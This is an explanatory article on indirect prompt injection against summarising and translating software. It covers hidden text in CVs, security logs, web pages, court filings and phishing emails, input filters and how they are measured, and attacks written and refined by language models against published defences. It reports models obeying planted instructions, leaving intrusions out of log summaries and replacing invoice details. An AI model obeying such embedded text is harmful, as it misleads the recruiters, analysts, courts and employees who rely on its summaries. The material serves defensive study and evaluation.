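# Prompt injections written by language models against summarising and translating software, and how well input filtering stops them

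## How summarising and translating software reads untrusted text

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which token, or short piece of text, is likely to come next and adding it to the text so far. Companies use such models to summarise and translate documents that their staff don't have the time or language skills to read. In a guide for software architects last updated in December 2023, IBM listed insurance claims, commercial contracts, patient records and customer-support cases as suitable for automatic summaries.

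People outside the company write many of those documents. A *content pipeline* is software that takes in documents, extracts their text, has a language model summarise or translate it, and passes on the result. The pipeline combines an outsider's words and the operator's instructions into one text, which the model then continues. If the outsider's words include an instruction and the model follows it, the outsider has carried out a *prompt injection*. The injected text is the *payload*. OWASP, a non-profit body that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. According to the security company Akamai, it is also first in the 2026 edition.

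### One CV on its way through the pipeline

Suppose a recruiter uses a pipeline that summarises each incoming CV in a paragraph and rates it. A candidate uploads a PDF, and the pipeline fetches it. Even at this stage, a filter can crudely screen uploads by refusing certain file types or senders.

Next the pipeline extracts plain text, which can differ from what a person sees on the page. A PDF stores characters with their colour, size and position, so a tool that reads the stored characters also collects white letters on a white background. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) tested several hiding methods on common extraction tools, and every tool that read the PDF's source extracted the hidden text as ordinary text. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) reviews the same mismatch in web pages and fonts, and places the weakness in the ingestion stage.

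Most input filters sit at this point, and there are two kinds. *Input validation* checks content against rules or a *detector* (a program, usually a small trained model, that labels text as injected or clean) and accepts or rejects it. For example, if the pipeline finds white text on a white page, it holds the CV back for a person to look at. *Prompt sanitisation* removes or disarms injected instructions before the model reads the content, and keeps the rest. In the same example, the pipeline would delete the white text and summarise the visible CV. An operator can run both. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes a CV-screening design in which one path computes a risk score for a human reviewer while a parallel path cleans the text that goes to the model.

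The software then has to split long documents, because every deployed model accepts only a fixed number of tokens (*ChunkRank*, 2026). LangChain's *Summarize Text*, a tutorial for a widely used programming toolkit, splits a blog post into 14 pieces of about 1,000 tokens, has the model summarise each one, and then has it merge the summaries. If the model copies an injected instruction into one of these summaries, the instruction enters the merging prompt, which a filter that examines only the original document does not check. The size of the pieces also affects detection. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose detectors did poorly on whole CVs, and attributed this to the length of the ordinary text, which overwhelms the injected part.

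The pipeline then assembles the *prompt*, the complete text that the model receives, by pasting the document into a template written by the developers. LangChain's template puts a one-line request for a concise summary first and the document directly after it, all inside the system message, which model providers reserve for the operator's own, most authoritative instructions. Translation set-ups vary. The one in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) keeps the instruction in the system message and sends only the source text as the user's message, which ordinarily contains requests for the model to act on. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) gives a more careful template, which wraps the source text in tags and adds an instruction to treat it strictly as text to translate and to follow no instruction inside it. The operator can therefore also intervene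 at assembly, by marking the untrusted text.

Older translation software did not need such a request. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems on Images with Text* (2026) explains that specialised translation models take tags for the source and target languages, whereas a general-purpose language model needs its task spelled out in a prompt. General-purpose models were also the easiest to divert in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024), which gave translation systems questions with added text requesting an answer instead of a translation. Commercial online systems resisted best, followed by language models that developers had fine-tuned (trained further) for translation.

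After the model returns its answer, a final filter can check it, for instance by testing whether a translation is in the right language. The result then goes to a person or another program. A recruiter who reads both the summary and the CV may notice that they don't match, but a program that sorts 500 candidates by rating and forwards the top 20 won't detect the mismatch.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

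The candidate can attack this pipeline without breaking into it, by adding a request for a high rating to the CV in type too small to see. The extraction tool collects the request, the template places it after the recruiter's instructions, and the model returns a better rating than the visible CV deserves. Security researchers call this *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker reaches the model only through content that the pipeline processes.

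A document can contain a payload without the attack succeeding. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) stresses this distinction because a detector that correctly reports a payload does not show whether the model would have followed it. Barach's benchmark therefore compares each injected CV with the same CV without the payload. It counts an attack as successful only if the screening model obeyed the injected instruction, the score rose by more than 10 points out of 100, or the verdict moved up to the most favourable class.

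Zhang and colleagues looked for hidden text in 196,682 real CVs from the recruiting company hireEZ and found it in about 1% of them. More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no explicit instruction, only material such as lists of skills, which candidates planted to influence keyword matching and similar steps. A filter that looks for commands would miss nearly all of this text, and most of it would not count as prompt injection under a strict definition. At most about 200 of the CVs, or one in a thousand, contained a hidden explicit instruction.

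Jailbreaking shares techniques with prompt injection but is a different attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates them by who attacks whom. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, typically to obtain harmful material the designer trained the model to withhold, while in a prompt injection a third party works against the user. The recruiter in the example wants an honest rating and is a victim of the attack.

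The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection in 2022, uses a different criterion. His definitions, reproduced in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, count an attack as prompt injection only if the developer's prompt joins trusted and untrusted text, and Willison (2024) complained that people keep using the term for jailbreaking. The two criteria usually agree, but they differ on cases like the one in Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026), where users typed text into the service's Advanced mode and sometimes got a chatbot's reply instead of a translation. That is prompt injection by Willison's criterion, even though the user gave the instruction and no third party took part. The industry uses the term more loosely still. The security company Pillar Security points out that both OWASP's 2025 list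 and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, file jailbreaking under prompt injection, so a product that promises protection against "prompt injection" may address either.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model has no built-in separation between instructions it should follow and text it should only process. When software summarises or translates a CV, for example, it combines the operator's instruction and the CV into one sequence of tokens, and the same layers of the model process all of it. *ASIDE* (2025) describes how standard models also use the same embedding (the list of numbers that stands for a token) whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data.

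Providers try to add the missing distinction with role tags, which mark each stretch of text as coming from the operator, the user, an outside tool or the model itself. They also train models to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these tags affect the role a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different tags and trained small classifiers to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because only the tags varied, the classifiers could learn only the tags' effect. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening in one open model. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was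 tagged as user text.

In a content pipeline, the relevant confusion is mistaking a document for a user. When Ye and colleagues put text that sounded like a user's request inside the tags for outside content, the models they tested registered it mainly as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make a model with tools leak data, the success rate rose with the measured confusion, from 2% where it was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This correlation does not prove that role confusion explains every injection, but it fits the weak record of tags and warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

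Software can mistake text for instructions even when no attacker is involved. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) studies failures that begin with harmless text that looks like an instruction, such as a to-do note or a formatting hint left in a document. Conventional input validation does not help much. A form can check that a date field contains a date, but a CV may legitimately contain almost any sentence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that valid input can still carry hostile instructions.

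### The comparison with SQL injection

Web developers have faced a similar problem, called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. If a carelessly written website builds a command by pasting a visitor's input into a template, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name and make the database run it. SQL injection led to breaches at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government in the 2010s, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

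Parameterised queries solved this problem without requiring anyone to recognise every malicious input. The developer sends the database a command with a placeholder, and the database works out the command's structure before it puts the visitor's input in the placeholder. The input then can't become part of the command, whatever it contains. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "detection lost and structure won" to sum up the history of this and other old flaws in which data was treated as commands.

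On 8 December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warned developers not to expect that prompt injection can be fixed the way SQL injection can. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research (it withholds most surnames), argues that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests a similar fix exists. A database handles commands and values by different rules, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", so there is no difference to enforce. Narisetty and colleagues argue similarly that English, unlike SQL, has no grammar that lets a parser tell code from data.

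Researchers are trying to build the distinction between instructions and data into language models. *ASIDE* rotates the embeddings of data tokens, so that a word is represented differently in a document than in an instruction, and its models scored better on tests of separating the two. The method still doesn't guarantee separation, whereas a parameterised query does so for every possible input. David C thinks there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix like the one for SQL injection.

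David C proposes a different comparison, with the *confused deputy*. In computer security, this is a privileged component that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. The CV pipeline fits this description because the candidate isn't allowed to edit the recruiter's shortlist but the pipeline is, and the payload gets the pipeline to edit it for the candidate. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because some risk of confusion remains whatever they do. Developers can still make confusion rarer and less harmful, but he adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. For the same reason, he distrusts lists of forbidden phrases and prefers to limit what the system can do.

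A pipeline that only writes summaries has few privileges in the usual sense, since it doesn't send payments or delete files. Its main privilege is that people believe what it writes. The recruiter assumes the rating is the software's assessment and has no sign that the candidate supplied it.

### How tests measure a filter

If filters can only lower the risk, their worth depends on measurement. Five terms recur, here with invented figures for the CV pipeline.

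| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, as the given test defines it | 15 of 200 CVs with payloads get an inflated rating: 7.5% |
| False positive rate | Share of clean texts that a filter wrongly flags | The filter holds back 10 of 1,000 honest CVs: 1% |
| Utility | How well the system does its proper task with the defence switched on | 90 of 100 summaries are accurate and complete: 90% |
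| Static test | A test with a fixed set of payloads, made without regard to the defence | Testers run the same 200 CVs against every filter |
| Adaptive test | A test in which the attacker changes the payload in response to the defence | Testers reword a payload after the filter catches it |

A low attack success rate means little by itself, because a system that does nothing also resists every attack. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both attack success and task completion in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Without any defence, the agent completed 80.0% of its ordinary tasks and 13.3% of attacks succeeded. Four defences in sequence reduced attack success to 0.0%, but the agent then completed only 5.0% of its ordinary tasks. A lighter pair of defences let 0.4% of attacks through and kept task completion at 77.5%. *The Devil is in the Context*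 (2026) found two defences that both had an attack success rate of 7.5%, but the system's utility was 40% with one and 90% with the other.

The rarer real attacks are, the larger the share of a filter's alarms that are false. At the prevalence Zhang and colleagues found, about 100 of every 10,000 CVs contain hidden payloads. A filter with a 1% false positive rate would flag 99 of the other 9,900, so even if it caught every payload, about half of its alarms would be false.

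Static tests are easy to run and let researchers compare defences on equal terms, but they become outdated. *The Devil is in the Context* reports that a recent model resisted all the selected older payloads even without a defence, while newly generated cases succeeded against it 17.5% of the time. Static tests can also make a defence look stronger than it is if its designer knew what kind of payload to expect. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

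A model's measured resistance to adaptive attacks depends on how many queries the attacker is allowed. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest number of queries tested.

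## What injected text has done to summaries and translations

Companies log the traffic on their networks, and some now have a language model summarise the logs for security staff. Intruders can write part of these logs, because the entries record text that they supply, such as the web address they requested or the username they tried. An intruder can therefore include a prompt injection in a break-in attempt, and the model will read it when it summarises the log. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measured how well this works.

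### Summaries that left out the attack

For each test condition, the researchers generated 200 artificial log entries, 120 of which recorded an attack, such as an attempt to break into a database. They added a payload to each of those 120 and gave the entries to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. One kind of payload imitated the log's layout, so that the entry appeared to end early and be followed by a trusted verdict. Another was falsely attributed to someone in authority, and a third was a plain command to ignore the model's instructions. A fourth, disguised as encoded text, failed in every condition. The table gives the attack success rates of the other three against summaries.

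| Defence | Imitated layout | False authority | Direct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 49% | 7% |
| Tags around each field and a warning that the contents are untrusted | 75% | 44% | 5% |
| Tags, warning and removal of suspicious phrases | 27% | 35% | 15% |
| Tags, warning and a fixed form for the answer | 38% | 24% | 0% |

The fixed form stopped the model from writing freely, but the model still had to choose between reassuring and alarming templates. Against the imitated layout, it chose wrongly 38% of the time because the payload had already changed how it interpreted the entry. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 9 points, so the gap between 27% and 38% is too small to show which of the two defences is better.

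Pandey and Bhujang counted an attack as successful if the summary accepted the injected instruction, left out the intrusion, or ended with a harmless verdict that the log contradicted. They also counted the summaries that gave the entry an explicit "benign" label. Where the success rate was 96%, the share with such a label was 0%. A model that sorts entries into categories has to state a verdict, but a summariser does not. In this test it usually left the intrusion out, described it mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitoring program that looks only for "benign" labels would miss nearly all of these attacks. (The label check was apparently strict, since the one hijacked summary that the researchers print does describe the entry as "classified as benign".)

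The payloads, rather than ordinary model error, probably caused the omissions. Entries with the encoded-text payload also recorded real intrusions, but none of the model's summaries of those entries counted as failures.

With no defence, attacks succeeded most often against summarising, at 38% averaged over all four kinds of payload, compared with 21% when the model only had to sort the entries. The ranking depends on the payload. The imitated layout worked better against summaries (96%) than against sorting (17%), while the false claim of authority worked better against sorting (68%) than against summaries (49%).

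The test used one model, artificial logs and fixed payloads. Models in late 2026 are far more capable than gpt-4o-mini, so the 96% figure is a poor estimate for a current product. The gap between false labels and silent omissions will probably matter for longer, because it comes from how summaries work.

### How to tell whether an attack on a summary worked

Summaries are harder for a program to check than categories because a summary has no single correct wording. Verma and Yadav (2025) faced this problem in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, which tested instructions hidden in web pages. They built 282 pages, including news articles, product listings and privacy policies. Half were clean, and the other half were copies with an instruction added to a part of the HTML (the page's code) that browsers do not display. An automated browser loaded each page and collected its full code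 and visible text. Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B then summarised the page in one paragraph.

Llama followed the hidden instruction on 41 of about 140 injected pages (29%), and Gemma on 22 (16%). The researchers hid the instruction in one of eight places on each page, chosen at random. The models followed it in only four of those places, which were the page's metadata, comments in the code, fully transparent text and, in two cases, a hidden script. Metadata and comments accounted for 29 of the 41 pages on which Llama followed the instruction.

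Verma and Yadav judged by hand whether each attack had worked, because they expected automatic scores to miss subtle changes. They also computed two automatic scores that compare the summary of each injected page with the summary of its clean version, where 1 means identical. The scores were almost the same for both models, although Llama followed the injected instructions nearly twice as often as Gemma. Average overlap in wording was 0.30 for Llama and 0.33 for Gemma, and average similarity in meaning was 0.70 for Llama and 0.69 for Gemma.

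A low overlap score does not reveal an attack, because two acceptable summaries of the same page can evidently differ a great deal in wording. Even if every hijacked Llama summary had no wording in common with its clean counterpart, the other 71% of pairs would need an average overlap of only 0.43 to produce the reported figure.

Judging by hand works well for conspicuous changes. In the study's printed example, the hidden text was an instruction to write in the style of a pirate, and the summary was full of pirate slang. A person comparing two fluent paragraphs could more easily overlook a missing sentence.

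Testers can reduce this problem by listing in advance the true facts a summary should contain and the false claims the attacker wants in it. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* used this method in a laboratory demonstration for Forcepoint, a company that sells email security. Gibney built an email summariser around Anthropic's claude-haiku-4-5 and gave it two versions of an invoice email. They looked almost identical on screen, but one contained 472 hidden characters in addition to the 537 visible ones.

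The summariser processed each version ten times. All ten summaries of the clean email contained the correct name and deadline. All ten summaries of the injected email contained the attacker's date and the attacker's amount, which was more than five times the real one. None of them kept the correct name or deadline or mentioned that the email contained a second set of details.

The demonstration shows that a summary can replace facts without leaving a trace, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. Gibney used one message and one model, and describes the unguarded design as the most vulnerable way to build such a system. The runs used the setting that minimises randomness in the model's output, so ten identical results are little more informative than one.

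A summary of a legal filing could include every fact on a list and still give one side's argument too much weight. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which oversees Brazil's courts, said in its June 2026 guidance on hidden commands (*Nota Técnica N. 2635739*) that a summary can look impartial even though hidden text has contaminated it. An output filter can catch a leaked password or a confidential case number because its developers can define those in advance, but they cannot define every way of slanting a summary.

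The council therefore recommends that summaries follow a fixed set of fields, such as the main facts, the requests and the disputed points, preferably with a reference to the supporting page for each. Reviewers can then check for gaps and unsupported conclusions. The council expects little from reviewers without these references, especially in courts with many cases, where their approval could become a formality.

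### Better summarisers that were easier to hijack

Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, avoided having to judge subtle changes by giving the attacker goals that a program can check. Their payloads were designed to make a summariser add a particular word at the end of its output or state the current date.

Suri and McCrae were testing a defence called JATMO. Most language models are trained to follow instructions of all kinds. JATMO starts from a model without that training and teaches it a single task from examples, in the hope that it will treat everything it receives as material for that task. Suri and McCrae trained three such models on 1,500 examples, each with three product reviews and a summary of them, but no instructions. For comparison, they trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had already been trained to follow instructions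 in general, on the same examples. They then tried 72 payloads for each of the two goals.

| Model | Overlap with reference summaries (0 to 1) | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.29 | 10% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.33 | 11% |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion parameters | 0.43 | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 | 100% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, so those whose summaries were closer to the references were also easier to hijack. Suri and McCrae conclude that models better at following instructions are also better at following malicious ones. JATMO helped considerably, but its three models still obeyed some payloads, and their summaries were much further from the references. The researchers suggest that base models learn to obey commands by training on the tutorials and forum posts in their original data.

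Four models are too few to establish a general rule. Apart from any difference in quality, GPT-3.5 Turbo is much larger than the other three and has the general training that JATMO is designed to avoid. The overlap score also favours it, because Suri and McCrae had GPT-3.5 write the reference summaries. Without GPT-3.5 Turbo, the pattern rests on three small models, all old by 2026. Size alone does not explain their results, since the 7-billion-parameter Llama resisted better than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen.

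### Instructions that should be translated

A translation model must translate instructions in the source text without obeying them. If a German form tells applicants to answer a question in block capitals, the English version must include that instruction. A summariser can often leave out an instruction without much loss.

A filter that deleted every instruction before translation would bring the attack success rate to zero, but readers would get an incomplete text. Even a perfect translation can be harmful, because it contains the injected instructions in a new language and another language model may process it next.

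In Miceli-Barone and Sun's test suite for translation systems, the payloads are instructions to answer a question instead of translating it. The reference output used for scoring translates both the payload and the question. The researchers used several automatic checks, such as whether the output ended with a question mark and was in the right language. They also had a GPT-4o mini model label each output as a translation, an answer or something else.

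With the simplest payload, general-purpose language models answered the question in 46% of cases. The rate was 26% for language models fine-tuned for translation and 14% for commercial online services. The labelling model labelled 6% of outputs as answers even when the test contained no payload, so a few points of each rate are probably labelling errors.

More elaborate payloads often produced output that was neither a translation nor an answer. An attack success rate that counts only answers leaves out these cases, in which the attacker failed to get the intended answer but still prevented the translation.

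The researchers compared payloads in the source language with payloads in English for two of the language pairs, Czech to Ukrainian and Japanese to Chinese. The commercial services did worse with the English payloads, and their losses were the largest of any group.

Systems that translated better also tended to resist injections better, the opposite of what Suri and McCrae found for summaries. The relationship was weak, with translation quality accounting for only about 14% of the variation in attack success between systems. Specialisation may explain both results, because in both studies language models that developers had specialised for one task resisted better than general-purpose ones. The specialised models had the best average translation quality on ordinary questions, but the best summariser in Suri and McCrae's study was a general-purpose model.

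Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) ran an earlier experiment, reported in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, that tested English payloads on models of different sizes from several families. The larger models were more susceptible under some conditions, which is another reason not to rely on a more powerful model.

These results are all from 2024, and there is little evidence on translation services since then. The main example is Google Translate's Advanced mode, which behaved like a chatbot in February 2026. *prompt injection in google translate reveals base model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced this on 7 February. A question about whether the model was conscious got an answer in about half of the attempts. Some other users reported the same behaviour on desktop computers, while others reported ordinary translations, particularly on phones. They may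 have been using different versions of the service.

According to the post, this happened because a model has to understand an instruction to translate it, and Google's training had not reliably separated understanding from obeying. Android Authority reported that the problem seemed to affect only certain languages, that the older Classic mode did not have it, and that Google had not commented publicly. The trials were informal, and users typed the text themselves. They show that a widely used translation service could follow instructions in its source text, but they don't establish how often it did, and nobody demonstrated an attack through a third party's document.

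### Hidden commands in court filings

Courts have documented some of the clearest attempts outside the laboratory. According to the OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026), a labour court in the Brazilian state of Pará detected instructions that two lawyers had hidden in a legal document to influence Galileu, the court's AI system, and fined them. By June 2026, Tavares had also reported recent cases in São Paulo and Paraíba, in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (2026).

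The practice then reached Brazil's highest courts. In September, two Supreme Court justices voted to fine a lawyer in that court's first prompt injection case. According to Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, the lawyer admitted the attempt and attributed it to anguish. Justice Cristiano Zanin denied using AI for his votes. Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, reports that Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a lawyer 5,000 reais for hiding commands in a petition. In November, the Superior Court of Justice, another high court, found hidden commands in at least 40 filings, according to Bonin (2026), in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*. That figure counts attempts, whether or not any software followed the commands.

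The best-documented case is a motion that a plaintiff without a lawyer filed in Connecticut on 24 July 2026, with tiny white text on a white background. The text was a request for any AI model that processed the document to agree with the plaintiff and help reverse an earlier ruling by the court's clerk. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* recounts that Judge Walter Spader was working through the file on paper when he noticed odd stretches of white space. He warned the plaintiff about concealed text and scheduled a hearing. The plaintiff hid more text in later filings, including on the morning of the hearing. At the hearing, he claimed he had been auditing the court's AI systems.

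The judge did not believe the plaintiff and penalised him for attempting the prompt injection by withdrawing his permission to file electronically. The plaintiff must now file on paper at the clerk's office. The attempt had no effect on the case because, the judge explained, his court reviews filings without AI (Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*).

Hidden commands could target opposing lawyers' software as well as a court's. Harris Beach Murtha, a law firm, points out that opposing lawyers now routinely run incoming documents through AI tools, and a hidden command could skew the summary they get. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that when lawyers tested hidden instructions, some models quickly flagged them and others did not.

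None of this shows that hidden text has changed a ruling, but known cases are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed, because courts learn of an attempt only when someone notices the text. An attack that slants a summary goes unrecorded if nobody compares the summary with the filing. In Connecticut, the text was found only because a judge read paper copies and wondered about the spacing.

### Payloads in phishing emails

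In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign whose emails also carried hidden instructions for AI assistants. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the visible message looked like ordinary internal correspondence and came with a password-protected attachment, which traditional security software has trouble inspecting. If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden text could make an assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox, and so send the recipient back to it.

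The sample email came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it pass filters that rely on sender reputation. These filters offer little protection when a payload comes from a trusted address.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text instructing the summarising model to add a false priority action that changed a supplier's payment details. An employee who followed the summary could send money to the attacker without seeing the instruction. Gibney's demonstration shows that an unprotected summariser can make this kind of substitution in an invoice, and Barracuda's findings show that attackers are trying it. Barracuda, which sells email protection, did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no victim or stolen money.

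## Injections written by language models

Testing a defence properly takes many different payloads, and people write them slowly, so researchers often use a language model instead. In the simplest method, they give the model a description of known attacks and ask for new examples. In more demanding methods, the model revises its payloads based on the target's responses, or researchers train it on the payloads that worked. Most published tests attack agents with tools, because a program can easily check whether an agent sent an email the user didn't request.

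### New payloads from a description of old ones

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. A simulated user asked the assistant to summarise recent emails or answer a question about them. Contestants tried to write an incoming email that would make the assistant send a message the user had not asked for. They produced 208,095 distinct payloads.

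After the contest, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read successful payloads from the second round and sort their techniques into 12 families. GPT-5.4 then wrote 500 new payloads from this description, without learning how any of them performed. Of the 500, 90 (18%) succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, and 10 (2%) succeeded against GPT-5.2.

This method requires an attacker to know what the target does and what kinds of attack exist, but not to query the target. Generating 500 short emails takes little effort. Most of the effort went into the description, which drew on months of work by the contestants.

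The test counted a payload as successful if the model made the unauthorised tool call, even if a detector would have caught the email first. In the contest's main round, where payloads also had to get past defences, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded, so the rates of 18% and 2% would probably be lower in a filtered pipeline. On the other hand, GPT-5.4 had no chance to improve payloads that failed. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that the two rates measure whether the techniques can be reused, not either model's worst-case vulnerability.

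### Why a 2% success rate can be enough

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 50 attempts give about a 64% chance of at least one success, and about 150 give 95%. If each has an 18% chance, ten attempts give 86%. A defence that halves the chance per attempt from 2% to 1% only raises the number of attempts needed for a 64% chance of at least one success from 50 to about 100.

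Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. Fifty rewordings of one idea tend to fail together against a model that recognises the idea, so they raise the chance of success far less than 50 independent attempts would. The same applies to a candidate who sends one doctored CV to 50 employers that all use the same screening software.

Attackers who learn from experience do better than the formula predicts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November 2026, teams of Gemini 4 Argon agents attacked the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash in 100 scenarios. They succeeded in 65% of the scenarios when they started each one with no record of earlier successes, and in 95% when they kept a record of what had worked.

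In the email contest, teams that eventually beat a detector based on text classification had made an average of 89 submissions beforehand, with a spread of 426. If every submission had had the same independent chance of success, the spread would have been about as large as the average. Teams differed in skill and worked on levels of different difficulty, and some evidently needed far more attempts than others.

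### Revising after feedback

With feedback, the attacking model proposes a payload, a program runs it against the target, and the model revises the payload based on the result. *IterInject* (2026) compared this with writing a payload once, testing both on nine goals against Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent. Payloads that a model had disguised in a single attempt achieved one goal. The full method, with repeated revision, achieved five and partly achieved three more.

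The attacker must be able to submit payloads and observe at least whether they worked, and observing more helps. In the Google DeepMind tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked another copy of itself and succeeded in 27% of scenarios when it could not read the target's reasoning and 39% when it could.

The main drawback is the number of queries needed. Nasr and colleagues ran such a search against many combinations of models and defences. For the combinations where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110. An attacker can send that many queries to a commercial model, provided that nobody notices them.

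The choice of attacking model matters too. The table shows how often three Gemini models succeeded within 150 queries in Google DeepMind's tests.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% |
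| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 97% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon looked perfectly secure until an equally capable model attacked it. A test with a weak attacker can therefore make a defence look better than it is, and a result from one year may not hold against the next year's models. The last three targets are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Every attacker succeeded against them, although they score well on ordinary capability tests. A company that runs its pipeline on such a model, perhaps to keep documents in-house, can't rely on those scores as evidence that the model resists injection.

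These figures are high partly because of how the researchers designed the test. They switched off the protections that Google places around its models. They also gave the attackers harmless goals, such as adding an unrelated entry to a health log, to measure obedience separately from a model's knowledge of security. A model might refuse an obviously harmful instruction delivered the same way. A smaller test against Gemini 3.6 Flash kept Google's protections on and used an open-weight model as the attacker, with only 25 queries. The attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, which is probably closer to what an outsider with modest means could achieve.

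### Training a model on its successes

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a program rewards the good ones, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce similar outputs more often. To train an attacker, researchers reward payloads that work. *PISmith* (2026) does this with black-box access, meaning the attacker can send text to the defended model and see its response but can't inspect its internals.

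According to *Learning to Inject* (2026), the attacker must at least be able to tell whether the target carried out the injected action. The paper's method also uses information about whether the target still completed the user's own task. Outsiders can rarely observe this on someone else's system, but they can on a test system they build themselves.

Training takes more resources at the start than a search does. *PIPETTE* (2026) explains that the trained model can then write payloads for new tasks without starting from scratch each time.

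Training an attacker model stalls when the target resists almost every injection. The algorithm compares several payloads written for the same task, so it needs at least one success and one failure among them. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) points out that against a robust frontier model, nearly every such group consists only of failures, which leaves the algorithm nothing to learn from. Trained attackers also tend to keep writing whatever style of payload earns rewards, so a tester who wants broad coverage gets many versions of one attack.

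### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, brought these methods together in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They chose 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking. Some of the defences reword or mark the prompt, some train the model further, some place a detector around it, and some run a check meant to be hidden from the attacker.

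For each defence, the researchers picked the automated attack they thought most likely to work. They mostly used either a search in which a language model revised earlier attempts, or an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Against one jailbreak defence they also used a gradient method, which calculates from the model's internals which tokens to change. Separately, they held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

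The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against defences that included text marking and most of the detectors. Success also varied by underlying model. With no added defence, the search succeeded in every scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 75% of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini.

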